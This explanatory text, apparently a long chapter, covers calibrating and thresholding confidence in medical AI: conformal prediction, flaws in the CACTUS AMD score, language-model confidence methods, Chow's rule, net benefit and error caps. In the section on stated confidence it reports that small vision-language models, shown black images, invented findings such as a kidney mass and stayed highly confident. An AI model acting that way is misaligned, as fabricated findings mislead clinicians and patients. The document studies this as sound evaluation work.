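*Machine learning classification with confidence* (Nouretdinov, Costafreda and colleagues, 2011) is an early medical application of conformal prediction. It used structural and functional MRI scans of people with depression and healthy controls, for both diagnosis and prognosis. The transductive version used in the study adds the new patient to the training data under each possible label in turn and recomputes everyone's nonconformity score. This suits small collections of scans because it needs no separate group of patients for comparison, but it takes more computing. The predictions were as accurate as those of standard methods such as the support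 vector machine, and each came with a valid measure of confidence.

"Valid" here means that, in the long run, sets at the 90% level miss the true diagnosis in at most 10% of patients. According to the lecture slides *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, the proof assumes that all cases come independently from the same probability distribution. The case of the man with the inherited disease violates that assumption, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients may violate it too.

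Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers all patients together, but a clinic that defers needs to know the error rate among the cases it accepts. Suppose 1,000 patients get sets at the 95% level, and 600 of the sets contain both labels. Those 600 can't be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors can fall on the 400 patients with a single label. If the clinic accepts the single labels and defers the rest, its error rate on accepted cases could be 12.5%. Rare diagnoses have a similar problem. Only 3% of people in the CACTUS data have stage 3 AMD, so a method could leave stage 3 out of every set and still meet the 95% level. Comparing each candidate label only with earlier patients who have that diagnosis fixes this, if there are enough of them.

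### How CACTUS scores a patient

Gherardini and colleagues cite the depression study when they argue that sufficient confidence depends on the application. However, the CACTUS confidence score isn't conformal, so it lacks the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

CACTUS first turns each continuous measurement into "up" or "down", using the cutoff that best separates some group of stages from the others. If the cutoff for age were 60, the 74-year-old woman would count as "age up". For each of the five stages the program then works out how common each value is, and builds a graph that links values according to how often one occurs given another. (It weights a link by how far this conditional probability is from 0.5, which the team treats as the mark of independence. In general it isn't. If 90% of people at some stage are over 60, an unrelated fact about a person leaves that figure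 at 90%, and the link still gets a large weight.)

In the version the team preferred, the weight of a value in a stage combines its frequency there with its PageRank, a measure of importance that Google devised for web pages. A patient's score for a stage is the sum of the weights of their values, and the stage with the highest score becomes the label. Adding the weights makes gaps in a record less damaging. An earlier version of CACTUS multiplied them, so a single weight near zero could reduce a stage's whole score to almost nothing.

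The dataset combines European studies that followed people for up to 25 years, and the team used each person's last visit. At that visit, 55% of people had no AMD, 27% were at stage 1, 11% at stage 2, 3% at stage 3 and 4% at stage 4. Graders assigned the stages from retinal images, which are not given to the program. The team also removed values at random to imitate incomplete records. The table shows balanced accuracy, which would be 20% by chance.

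| Method | Original data | 80% of values removed |
|---|---|---|
| CACTUS, PageRank version | 34% | 27% |
| CACTUS, frequencies only | 32% | 28% |
| XGBoost | 31% | 25% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 24% |
| Random forest | 30% | 23% |
| Support vector machine | 27% | 21% |

CACTUS beats the standard methods by only 3 points on the original data, and it still mislabels an average of two in three people at each stage. Vitamin and mineral supplements were among its most influential features, and the team points out that people with advanced AMD take them to slow the disease. People with undiagnosed AMD don't have that reason to take them, so this information would be missing for the patients who need the model most.

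### A tie with high confidence

The program computes its confidence from the five stage scores $C_i$. It takes the average gap between the winning stage $m$ and each of the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \ne m} |C_m - C_i|,$$

where $N$ is the number of stages. It then rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. Gherardini and colleagues intend the score to be high when a single stage stands out and low when all the stages are close. It fails in between, when two stages are close and the others are far behind:

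| Scores for stages 0 to 4 | Gaps to the winner | Average gap | Gap to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4.5, 4, 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 5, 5, 5 | 3.75 | 0 |

The second patient's record fits stages 0 and 1 equally well, so the choice between healthy and diseased is arbitrary. CACTUS nevertheless assigns this patient nearly twice the confidence it assigns the first, whose record clearly fits one stage best. The woman with the half-empty record is in a similar position to the second patient, because her record fits stage 0 only slightly better than stage 2. If the other three stages fit badly, her score could still be high enough for the clinic to accept the label.

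A little algebra shows where this comes from. The formula is the same as

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,(C_m - \bar{C}),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average of all five scores, so the runner-up counts no more than the stage in last place. With only two classes the average gap is the gap to the runner-up, and the problem disappears. With five, the builder could simply use the gap to the runner-up, or the maximum class probability. Putting the scores in the table through a softmax gives 57% for the first patient and just under 50% for the second, which is the right order.

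It is unclear how often such ties occur in the real data, and the average gap may still rank most patients sensibly. If the rescaling uses the smallest and largest gaps in the dataset, as is common, one extreme patient can also shift everyone else's score, and a threshold of 15 won't mean the same thing in different clinics.

### The 15% threshold

Gherardini and colleagues report, for example, that a confidence threshold of 15% makes it possible to apply CACTUS confidently to half of the population, with a balanced accuracy of 27%, which they note is above chance.

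The 27% figure is odd, because balanced accuracy over the whole population is 34%, and a clinic that accepts only the more confident half of its labels should do better than that. If the 27% describes the accepted half, the other half would have a balanced accuracy of around 41%, and the clinic would do better to accept the labels with low confidence.

The caption of the figure behind this example suggests another explanation. It describes the curves as cumulative from the left, so that the value at 20% confidence covers everyone with a confidence between 0 and 20%. On that reading, the 27% belongs to the half of the population *below* the threshold, whose labels a clinic would defer. The accepted half would be the one at around 41%. (Both estimates of 41% are rough, because the balanced accuracies of two halves don't average exactly to that of the whole.)

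The second reading seems more likely. The score would then rank cases in the right direction, but the claim would be weaker because the quoted accuracy would describe the wrong patients. Even in the accepted half, roughly six labels in ten would be wrong, averaged over the stages. This reading would also undermine the choice of the PageRank version. The team picked the version with the highest balanced accuracy at 50% to 90% of the population, and if those shares start from the least confident patients, the rule favors a version that does well where its confidence is low.

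The figure alone can't confirm either reading, because the text and the caption are inconsistent about which panels show which version of CACTUS. A table of error rates among patients at or above each threshold, with a separate row for each stage, would show which reading is correct. The team also suggests, more broadly, that when confidence is low, the program should name the missing data that would help most. That suggestion doesn't depend on this example, but it requires a score that can detect a tie.

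### Confidence from a language model

A language model has no single number that a clinic can read off as its confidence. Builders have four main ways to get one.

The first measure of confidence is token probability. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of one wording of the answer, but a diagnosis can have several wordings. If a model gives 45% to "heart attack" and 40% to "myocardial infarction", its probability for the diagnosis is 85%, so the probability of either wording alone understates its confidence. Training a model to follow instructions also tends to inflate these probabilities.

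Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tested whether the format of the answer causes poor calibration. They trained one medical model in two ways. One version wrote its answers as text, and they calculated its confidence by taking the token probability of every possible answer and rescaling these to add up to 1. The other read the list of options and learned to give a probability for each. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

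| Task | Answers as text | Probability for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the tissue or organ in an image | 26 | 8 |
| Finding abnormalities on chest X-rays | 30 | 1 |
| Counting blood cells | 42 | 4 |
| Estimating measurements from heart and eye images | 13 | 9 |

The two versions' answers were about equally accurate, except in counting, where the second version's average error was larger (2.5 cells against 2.1). The gain in calibration is large, but it may not be due to the format alone, because the second version also had an extra trained component and more labels per image. In counting, the probabilities recovered from the first version never gave the correct count the highest probability in 126 images, which Tang and Chen attribute to the recovery method.

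Listing the options also brings back the closed-list problem. When Tang and Chen removed the correct answer from the options, the model usually chose a plausible runner-up. The man with the inherited disease would be misdiagnosed in the same way, although Tang and Chen present the result as a strength because the model did not collapse.

### Stated confidence and a black image

The second way to measure confidence is to prompt the model to give its answer and then a confidence rating, for example from 1 to 10. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, and a clinician can read the result directly.

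Without further training, a model's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the easiest of three benchmarks, Qwen2-VL answered 59% of questions correctly, and its average confidence was 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong. On the hardest, it answered only 20% correctly, and its calibration error of 79 points implies that it was still about 99% confident.

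Senoglu and colleagues suspected that the models were answering partly from the wording of the questions. They prepared each training question in four versions, with either the real image or a black one, and either the original wrong options or substitutes. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. Another training term required confidence to fall as much as accuracy did when the image was black.

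Given a black image, both models described findings that weren't there. Asked to name an abnormality, MedGemma described a photograph of a retina and chose optic neuritis. For another question, it reported "a solid, homogenous mass in the hilum" and chose kidney cancer. Some answers to black images were correct because the question and its options contained enough clues. A fluent description of a scan is therefore no evidence that the model has used the scan. A clinic can easily test for this by sending the model a black image and checking whether its confidence drops.

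The training helped most with ranking. The table gives MedGemma's results on the easiest benchmark, which also supplied its training questions. SteerConf is a method that puts the same question to a model several times, with prompts that urge more or less caution, and combines the answers.

| MedGemma | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15 points | 63 |
| SteerConf | 5 points | 69 |
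| Trained with black images | 18 points | 93 |

SteerConf has by far the lowest calibration error, largely because its scores cluster around the model's average accuracy, but the trained model is much more useful for deferral. The trained model's remaining calibration error is mostly underconfidence, which recalibration can correct. Its confidence averages about 64%, while 80% of its answers are right. When Senoglu and colleagues dropped the term that ties confidence to the loss of evidence, the AUROC fell from 93 to 74.

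The improvement didn't extend to the hardest questions, which require several steps of clinical reasoning. On those, the AUROC stayed at about 50, or chance level, for every method and both models. In a simulation with a threshold of 6 out of 10, MedGemma's wrong recommendations on those questions fell from 76 per 100 patients before training to 25 after. Nearly all of that drop came from recommending less often, since the score couldn't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models have only 4 and 7 billion parameters, so much larger ones may do better.

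### Agreement and a second question

The other two ways to measure confidence are to run the model several times and measure how far the answers agree, or to show it the finished answer and ask whether it is right. Agreement is the kind of signal Ren thought might work for the midwifery assistant in Zanzibar. Measuring agreement requires several runs per patient, and if the model misreads a report the same way every time, its answers will agree even though they are wrong.

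Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, compared the two on 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Their system, Decision2Care, examines a patient's record step by step. It chooses each test and the final diagnosis from lists of options, and its underlying model gives a probability for every option. After the diagnosis it answers one more yes-or-no question, which is whether the proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission, given the results collected. The probability of "yes" is the confidence score. (The system also estimates along the way whether the evidence is sufficient to name a diagnosis, but does not act on the answer.)

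The comparison system, MIRA-v2, writes its reasoning as text and measures its confidence by the agreement among five complete runs. Decision2Care's second question had an AUROC of 83, while MIRA-v2's agreement measure had AUROCs of 83, 83 and 87 with different underlying language models. The differences could be due to chance. Decision2Care's diagnosis and confidence together cost about a quarter of a cent per patient, compared with 19 to 73 cents for MIRA-v2's five runs.

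The next table shows how errors rise with coverage in one run of Decision2Care.

| Accepted cases | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.80 | 27% | 1 of 148 | 0.7% |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 49% | 4 of 269 | 1.5% |
| Most confident 70% | 70% | 19 of 382 | 5.0% |
| All | 100% | 71 of 546 | 13.0% |

The score ranks cases well, but it isn't calibrated. The first two rows imply that 121 cases had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.80 and that only 3 were wrong. Diagnoses with a score of about 75% were therefore correct 97.5% of the time. A clinic that took the score literally would expect about 30 errors among those patients and might refer all of them unnecessarily. Bao and colleagues say they assessed the score only as a ranking, and that a hospital would have to check the score's calibration and threshold on its own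 patients.

### Taking the evidence away

If the score reflects evidence, it should fall when evidence is removed. Bao and colleagues tested this by rerunning all 546 cases five times without the patient's history. In five more runs, they kept the history but replaced the results that would confirm the disease with normal ones. For example, they gave a patient with pancreatitis normal pancreatic enzyme results and a normal scan report. The threshold stayed at 0.70.

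| Evidence | Correct diagnoses, all cases | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 86.5% | 49.7% | about 2% |
| No history | 59.4% | 35.1% | 2.5% |
| Confirming results made normal | 22.2% | 4.2% | 15.7% |

The confidence score worked as it should when the system lacked the history. The system made three times as many mistakes, but it deferred almost all of the additional ones to the clinician, so the accepted labels were nearly as reliable as before.

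The second test is harsher, because false normal results are misleading as well as uninformative. Coverage fell to only about 23 patients per run, and the system deferred about 99% of its wrong diagnoses, but nearly one in six of the labels it still accepted was wrong. The high rate of deferred errors is reassuring for the hospital as a whole, but a clinician given an accepted label would care about the error rate among accepted labels, and couldn't tell from the score that it had risen about eightfold.

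Real records mislead the system in smaller ways, as in the four confident errors among the complete records. In each, a single imaging report had raised the system's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. One patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system adopted that diagnosis without ever ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When Bao and colleagues added the enzyme result from the patient's file, the system kept its diagnosis, but its confidence dropped to 0.62, so the case would have gone to a clinician.

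## Setting the threshold from the harm of a wrong label

In the table of ten invented cases, raising the threshold from 50 to 65 prevented one missed case of AMD and sent two more patients to a clinician. Suppose the clinic rates the harm of a missed case at 100 and the burden of an appointment at 2, in any common unit. The two extra appointments then add a burden of 4 and prevent a harm of 100, so 65 is the better threshold. The clinic can also calculate its threshold directly from figures like these if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

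### Chow's rule

In the simplest version, every wrong label does the same harm $c$, every deferral costs $d$, and a correct label costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of the most probable diagnosis. If the clinic accepts the label, it will be wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is $(1-p)c$. If the clinic defers, it loses $d$. Accepting is at least as good when

$$(1-p)\,c \le d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{c}.$$

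This is Chow's rule, which is usually dated to his 1970 paper on errors and rejections. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already in 1957 derived the best classifier for a fixed deferral penalty.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two figures. If a wrong label is as bad as 10 unnecessary appointments, the threshold is 0.90, and if it is as bad as 50, the threshold is 0.98. A clinic that uses a threshold of 0.90 is therefore treating a wrong label as equal to 10 unnecessary appointments, even if nobody there chose that ratio.

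With two labels, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so deferring is never worthwhile once its harm, $d$, reaches half the harm of an error, $c$. The top probability can be as low as 0.2 with the five stages of AMD, so deferring can be worthwhile until $d$ reaches 80% of $c$.

The harm assigned to deferral, $d$, has to include the harm of the clinician's own mistakes. The probabilities also have to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) correctly objects that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, but the rule doesn't need them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when $d/c$ is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

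Errors in the probabilities can be large, though. Decision2Care's diagnoses with a score of about 0.75 were right 97.5% of the time. If a wrong label is as harmful as ten deferrals, accepting one of those diagnoses has an expected loss of a quarter of an appointment, but a threshold of 0.90 on the raw score would defer them all. If recalibration isn't possible, a separate threshold for each diagnosis can help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that this gives a better trade-off between wrong labels and deferrals than Chow's rule when the probabilities are inaccurate.

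### When a miss does more harm than a false alarm

A missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, and usually the miss is worse. Let $p$ now be the probability that the patient has the disease, and let a false negative cost $c_{FN}$ and a false positive $c_{FP}$. The clinic has three options:

| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Report "no disease" | $p\,c_{FN}$ |
| Report "disease" | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ |
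| Defer | $d$ |

Reporting "no disease" is at least as good as deferring when $p \le d/c_{FN}$. Reporting "disease" is at least as good as deferring when $p \ge 1 - d/c_{FP}$. Between the two cut-offs, the model defers to the clinician.

Suppose the harm of a false negative is 100, that of a false positive 10 and that of a deferral 2. The cut-offs are then 2/100 = 0.02 and 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. If deferral is impossible, there is a single cut-off where the two labels have equal expected harm, $p\,c_{FN} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, which gives 10/110, or 0.091. A patient with a 10% chance of disease would then get the label "disease" although nine in ten such patients are healthy, so the label is more an instruction to act as if the disease were present than a statement that the patient has it.

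The next table keeps the two harms and changes the price of deferral.

| Price of a deferral | "No disease" up to | "Disease" from | Width of the deferral zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 9.09 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0 |

The zone vanishes when $d$ reaches $c_{FN}c_{FP}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$, which is 9.09 here. At any higher price the clinic never defers and uses the single cut-off.

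Because the harms are unequal, each label also needs its own confidence threshold. If deferring a patient has a loss of 2, the clinic should accept "disease" at 80% confidence but "no disease" only at 98%. A patient labeled "no disease" with 90% confidence should see a clinician, because accepting the label has an expected loss of 10. A patient labeled "disease" with 85% confidence doesn't need to, because the expected loss is only 1.5. If the clinic ranked the two patients by confidence alone, it would wrongly defer the one labeled "disease" first.

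The harm of deferral can also differ between patients. *MOBA* (2019) describes a model by Tortorella that assigns separate harms to deferring people with and without the disease. If the wait for a specialist is long, a deferred patient with the disease also loses treatment time. Suppose this raises the harm to 12 for people with the disease and leaves it at 2 for everyone else. The lower cut-off hardly moves (0.022), but the upper one drops from 0.80 to 0.40, because waiting is now worse, relative to a false alarm, for people who are probably ill. The drawback is that the clinic has to supply one more figure.

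With more than two diagnoses, the clinic calculates the expected loss of each possible label, picks the label with the smallest, and accepts it if that loss is below $d$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out the rule in this general form. Suppose the clinic counts a loss of 10 for each stage a label is too low and 2 for each stage it is too high, and a calibrated model gives the woman with the half-empty record these probabilities.

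| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | 5% | 42% | 5% | 3% |
| Expected loss if reported | 11.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Stage 2 is the best label to report, even though stage 0 is more probable. The clinic should still defer if the harm of deferring is 2, but report stage 2 if that harm is 5.

### Where the figures for harm come from

Doctors faced this problem before they had classifiers. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, when no further test is available. (They later added thresholds for ordering a test.) Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, go through the derivation. Let $B$ be how much better off a person with the disease is with treatment than without it, and $H$ how much worse off a person without the disease is with treatment than without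 it. Treatment gains $pB$ on average and loses $(1-p)H$, so the doctor should treat when

$$p \ge \frac{H}{H+B} = \frac{1}{1+B/H}.$$

If $B$ is 100 and $H$ is 10, the treatment threshold is 0.091, the same as the single cut-off above. A patient with a false negative misses the benefit of treatment, and one with a false positive suffers its harm, so $B$ corresponds to $c_{FN}$ and $H$ to $c_{FP}$. Both can be measured in deaths, life expectancy, quality-adjusted years or money, as long as they use the same unit.

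Clinical trials can supply some of the figures needed to set a threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a stroke or another serious side effect in 1% of people. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking once the risk of a heart attack reaches 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A threshold can therefore become outdated when treatment improves, even if the classifier and the patients stay the same.

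The 10% in this example is the risk of a heart attack, not the probability of having heart disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If half of untreated people with a disease would have the harmful event, a 10% risk of the event corresponds to a 20% probability of the disease. For the AMD classifier, a cut-off derived for the risk of losing one's sight would be wrong for the probability of being at stage 2.

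The other way to get the figures is to ask doctors or patients. A doctor in the guide by Vickers and colleagues would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man whose threshold for having the biopsy is a 20% risk regards a miss as four times worse. People may find it easier to say how many biopsies they would accept than how many times worse a miss is, and either answer can be calculated from the other.

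*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies this to a decision close to deferral, whether to send a sample of breast cells for expert review or a tissue test. It considers thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, 2.3 times as bad. Chow's rule gives 20 rather than 19 at the 5% threshold, because $d/c_{FN}$ is 1/20. The two figures are consistent because a patient with cancer who goes to the expert also uses up a referral, so catching the cancer saves 20 − 1 = 19.

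Doctors have made little use of the threshold model. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They offer several reasons, including that people don't weigh risks the way the theory assumes, that users have applied the model to the wrong probability, and that it left out what patients care about. A clinic that calculates a cut-off of 0.02 should expect some of its doctors to find it absurd, and they may be right if the calculation left out something they know.

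### Net benefit

Once a clinic has a threshold, it can check whether using the model at that threshold does more good than ignoring it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure for this called net benefit. For $n$ patients and a threshold probability $p_t$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

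The last factor is an exchange rate. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has an aggressive cancer. The test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Out of 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The table compares the test with doing a biopsy on everyone. Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit of 0.

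| Threshold | A miss is worse by | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.018 | −0.125 |

A man who is very worried about cancer should skip the test and have the biopsy. At the other two thresholds, the test is the best of the three options. A decision curve plots net benefit across thresholds.

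Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit would be a mistake. The test scores better at 5% than at 20% only because unnecessary biopsies count for less at 5%, and the threshold is meant to express how much they count. That value judgment has to be made before the threshold is chosen. Vickers and colleagues also describe decision curves as a tool for research rather than for direct use in the clinic.

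This form of net benefit covers only two actions, so it can't account for cases the model defers. A clinic that uses deferral can instead add up a loss of $c_{FN}$ for each false negative, $c_{FP}$ for each false positive and $d$ for each deferral, then compare the total with the loss from sending every patient to a specialist.

### A price or a cap

Many clinics would find it easier to set a limit, such as "at most 2% of accepted cases may be wrong", than to put a number on the harm of an error. One reason, given by Franc and colleagues, is that the harm of an error and the burden of a deferral may be measured in different units. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments could instead cap deferrals and accept whatever error rate results. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses "learning to reject" for methods that assign numerical penalties to errors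 and deferrals, and "selective prediction" for those that fix a target error rate or coverage.

Franc and colleagues prove that all of these lead to the same form of rule, in which the model accepts a case when its expected loss is below some cut-off. The cut-off is $d$ when each deferral is assigned a fixed loss $d$, but under a cap it depends on which other patients come to the clinic.

Suppose two clinics each use the same calibrated model on 1,000 patients. One screens the general public, and the other sees patients whom doctors referred because something looked wrong.

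| Confidence in the label | Screening: patients | Screening: wrong labels | Referral: patients | Referral: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 |
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 400 | 20 |
| 85% | 40 | 6 | 200 | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 200 | 80 |

If an error does as much harm as ten deferrals, Chow's threshold is 0.90, and both clinics accept the top two rows. If the error rate among accepted cases is capped at 2%, the screening clinic can accept the top three rows, with 17 errors in 980 cases (1.7%). The referral clinic can accept only the top row, because adding the second would result in 22 errors in 600 cases (3.7%).

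So under the cap, the model labels a patient at the screening clinic who has a 15% chance of a wrong label, while a patient at the referral clinic with a 5% chance has to wait for a specialist. The many easy cases at the screening clinic leave room under the cap for a few risky ones. Measured in deferrals, the total loss under the cap is 190 at the screening clinic and 820 at the referral clinic. With the threshold set from the harm of a wrong label, the losses are 170 and 620.

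(Strictly, the referral clinic could accept about one in six of the patients in its second row before reaching 2%. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues picks them by lottery. A confidence score with finer steps would make this unnecessary, and it is hard to imagine a clinic explaining it to a patient.)

Every cap implicitly sets how many deferrals are worth accepting to prevent one error. Chow showed that the slope of the error-reject curve equals the chance of error at the cut-off, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. If the next ten deferrals would prevent one error, a clinic that stops there values an error at ten deferrals. Under the 2% cap, one error counts as much as somewhere between 2.5 and 6.7 deferrals in the screening clinic, and between 20 and 100 in the referral clinic. A committee that prefers a cap could calculate this figure for its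 own patients and check whether it agrees with the result.

A cap that counts all errors alike can also hide the worst ones. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested capped thresholds on models for intensive care. With a cap of 10%, the models that predict death in hospital could issue 86% to 97% of their predictions without review. But in one of the two main datasets only 9.2% of patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would stay under the cap and miss every death. For a prolonged stay in intensive care, which is more common and harder to predict, a cap of 20% allowed an average of only 15% of predictions without review, and a cap of 10% almost never allowed any. A separate cap for each label, or one on the total harm, would avoid the problem with deaths.

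### Who sets the acceptable risk

Because the burden of a deferral varies from clinic to clinic, a manufacturer can't make this choice for every buyer. Yu and colleagues propose that a governance committee at each institution set, document and revise the parameters, and they call the permitted error rate a policy choice that data can't settle.

The calculation can also include the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number that expresses how bad the patient considers it compared with the harm of the disease. For someone who dreads a stroke twice as much as a heart attack, the 10% threshold for the heart drug becomes 20%. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* describes an older scheme in which doctors could work out a threshold for each disease before seeing any patients, using the values of the general population.

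When the threshold is set from the harm of a wrong label, one patient's values change only that patient's cut-offs. Suppose two people each have a 3% chance of AMD. The clinic's lower cut-off is 0.02, so it would normally defer both. If one of them lives a day's travel away and puts the burden of an appointment at 5 instead of 2, that person's cut-off rises to 0.05, and the clinic can report "no disease". A cap doesn't allow this so easily because it applies to the accepted cases as a group. Every risky label the clinic accepts at one patient's request leaves less room under the cap for other patients.

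Personal thresholds should have limits. One patient's appointment can mean a longer wait for others in the queue, so it seems reasonable for patients to weigh the harms they would bear themselves and for the clinic to decide how much weight to give the specialist's time. Vickers and colleagues suggest another limit, a range of reasonable thresholds that depends on the procedure. They think it would be unreasonable for any doctor or patient to require a risk above 20% before a prostate biopsy. For the much safer skin biopsy, a threshold of 2% or 3% might be plausible. The program has to report its probability, because nobody can apply a personal threshold to a label alone.

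### The default of 0.9

Software often comes with a round number as its confidence threshold. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system that checks the actions an AI assistant proposes when coordinating care, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility. The system does not diagnose, but it sometimes needs a clinical fact, such as whether a patient's circulation is unstable. It uses measurements like blood pressure when they are available. Otherwise, a separate program can read the notes and propose "stable" or "unstable" with a confidence score. If the score is below 0.9, ClinGuard changes the answer to "unknown" and passes the question to a person.

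Wu and colleagues call 0.9 a conservative starting default and expect 0.95 or more for irreversible or urgent actions. By Chow's rule, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 are right when an error is 10 and 20 times as harmful as a deferral, respectively. Whether 0.9 is conservative depends on the error. If wrongly calling a patient stable is 50 times as bad as asking a doctor to look, "stable" needs a threshold of 0.98. "Unstable" could have a lower one, but the default uses 0.9 for both.

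ClinGuard's threshold of 0.9 is provisional. Each hospital is meant to adjust it while the system runs without acting, by comparing how often staff override its decisions with how many near misses it catches. A named owner is responsible for each rule, and local values must stay within declared ranges. Nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds on a hospital's own data. Until someone does, 0.9 is a guess about how harmful errors are compared with deferrals, and the use of the same figure in other software is not evidence that it is right.

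### Less confidence for transparent systems

Yu and colleagues, who all work at the Mayo Clinic, tested a more elaborate convention in which a system that explains itself well needs less confidence. Their idea was that a highly explainable system with a confidence of 0.65 might be safer than an opaque one with 0.75, and they treated this as a hypothesis. Each prediction gets a trust score from its calibrated confidence $C$, the quality of its explanation $E$ and its agreement with guidelines $S$, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital accepts the prediction when

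$$0.60\,C + 0.24\,E + 0.16\,S \;\ge\; 0.5 + 0.2\,(1-E).$$

A better explanation raises the score on the left and lowers the threshold on the right. Collecting the terms gives $0.60\,C + 0.44\,E + 0.16\,S \ge 0.70$. As $E$ rose from 0.25 to 0.40 across the models tested, the required confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.70. In Chow's terms, an error is as harmful as about five deferrals in the system with the worst explanations and about three in the one with the best.

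The formula fails when explanations are better than these. With $S$ at its typical value of 0.65, an $E$ above about 0.67 brings the required confidence below 0.5, the lowest confidence a model with two labels can have. A system with explanations that good would never defer, even when its prediction was no better than chance.

In the tests, the explanations made almost no difference to which cases went to a clinician. On 1,000 intensive-care patients, the rule accepted 765 predictions about the length of stay, of which 141 were wrong. Accepting the 765 most confident predictions gave 140 errors, and the two methods agreed on 99.4% of patients. This was because $E$ hardly varied between patients for any given model. It did vary with trivial changes to the software. When the team changed how it filled in missing values, one model's $E$ rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and the rule accepted 60% of its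 predictions instead of 52%. The original weights had come from a search that used no patient outcomes. When the team repeated the search with outcomes, all the weight went to confidence.

One version of the idea fits Chow's rule. If a good explanation helps a doctor notice that a label is wrong, the label does less harm, $c$ is smaller, and the threshold should come down. But someone would have to show that the explanations have this effect. In a study by Yu and colleagues, three physicians rated 50 of them and gave an average of 2.1 out of 5 for usefulness. The ratings had no clear relation to $E$. Some of the explanations described a normal temperature as a fever, and the physicians knew whether each prediction had been right, so we can't tell from the study whether the scoring or the explanations were at fault.

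Yu and colleagues conclude that transparency could help only if it carries information about errors in individual cases that confidence does not. Until someone shows that it does, they would use transparency only when an institution decides whether a system may work without review and how many errors to allow it. For example, a system that has not passed a transparency review might get a stricter cap on errors. For individual patients, they would rely on calibrated confidence.

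## Deciding whether to gather more data

The clinic can accept the program's label for the woman with the half-empty record or send her to a specialist. It could also photograph her retinas, order the missing genetic test, or have her fill in the diet questionnaire before deciding. Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how accurate it is, how much trouble it causes, and whether its result could change what the clinic does next.

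### The testing and test-treatment thresholds

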